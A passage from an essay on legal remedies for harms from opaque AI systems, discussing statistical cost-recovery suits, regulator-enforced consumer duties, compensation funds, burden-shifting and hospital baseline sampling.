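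A regulator could avoid having to prove each person's case by claiming for the total harm. British Columbia passed a law in 2000 that lets the province sue tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers as a group. The province can prove its case with statistics, without identifying individual patients. Once it proves that a company breached a duty and that smoking can cause the disease, the court presumes much of the rest, and the company can try to reduce its share of the cost. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 2005. This model comes closest to indirect discrimination law, although the province still has to prove wrongdoing.

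Britain already has part of what such a system needs to cover financial losses. Its Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the results, including for different groups. Customers can't sue over a breach of this duty, but the regulator can enforce it and, in some circumstances, order an industry to compensate them. A bank whose AI adviser left customers worse off could therefore face action even if nobody could explain the advice. But this works only if the regulator has enough money and is willing to act, and the US agencies' withdrawal from disparate impact cases shows how quickly that can change.

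A compensation fund can pay people without establishing what caused each injury. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes funds for AI harms modelled on schemes for toxic waste, nuclear accidents and vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for the US vaccine fund, and roughly 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay all 300 patients even if nobody could tell which of them the system had harmed. But if every hospital paid the same levy, a hospital with 300 missed cases would have no more reason to improve than one with 200. The levy would have to rise with each hospital's extra cases, which would reopen the argument about how many missed cases to expect.

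*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* also proposes shifting the burden of proof to the company when the system is too opaque for the claimant to prove fault. The company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For the hospital, the equivalent would be to show that it monitored its results and that no other suitable system, setting or staffing arrangement would have missed fewer patients. It could try to do this without explaining the model, much as the retailer can justify its hiring software.

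Judges are unlikely to develop all of this from negligence law, because someone has to decide in advance which outcomes count and what to compare them with. A legislature could decide this for one use at a time, starting with uses where hospitals already count the injuries. It could require a hospital to have nurses sort a random sample of patients before it switches to the system and at intervals afterwards, and to record the results by type of patient. A court would then have a comparison group from the hospital's own records, collected before either side knew which expected figure would help its case.
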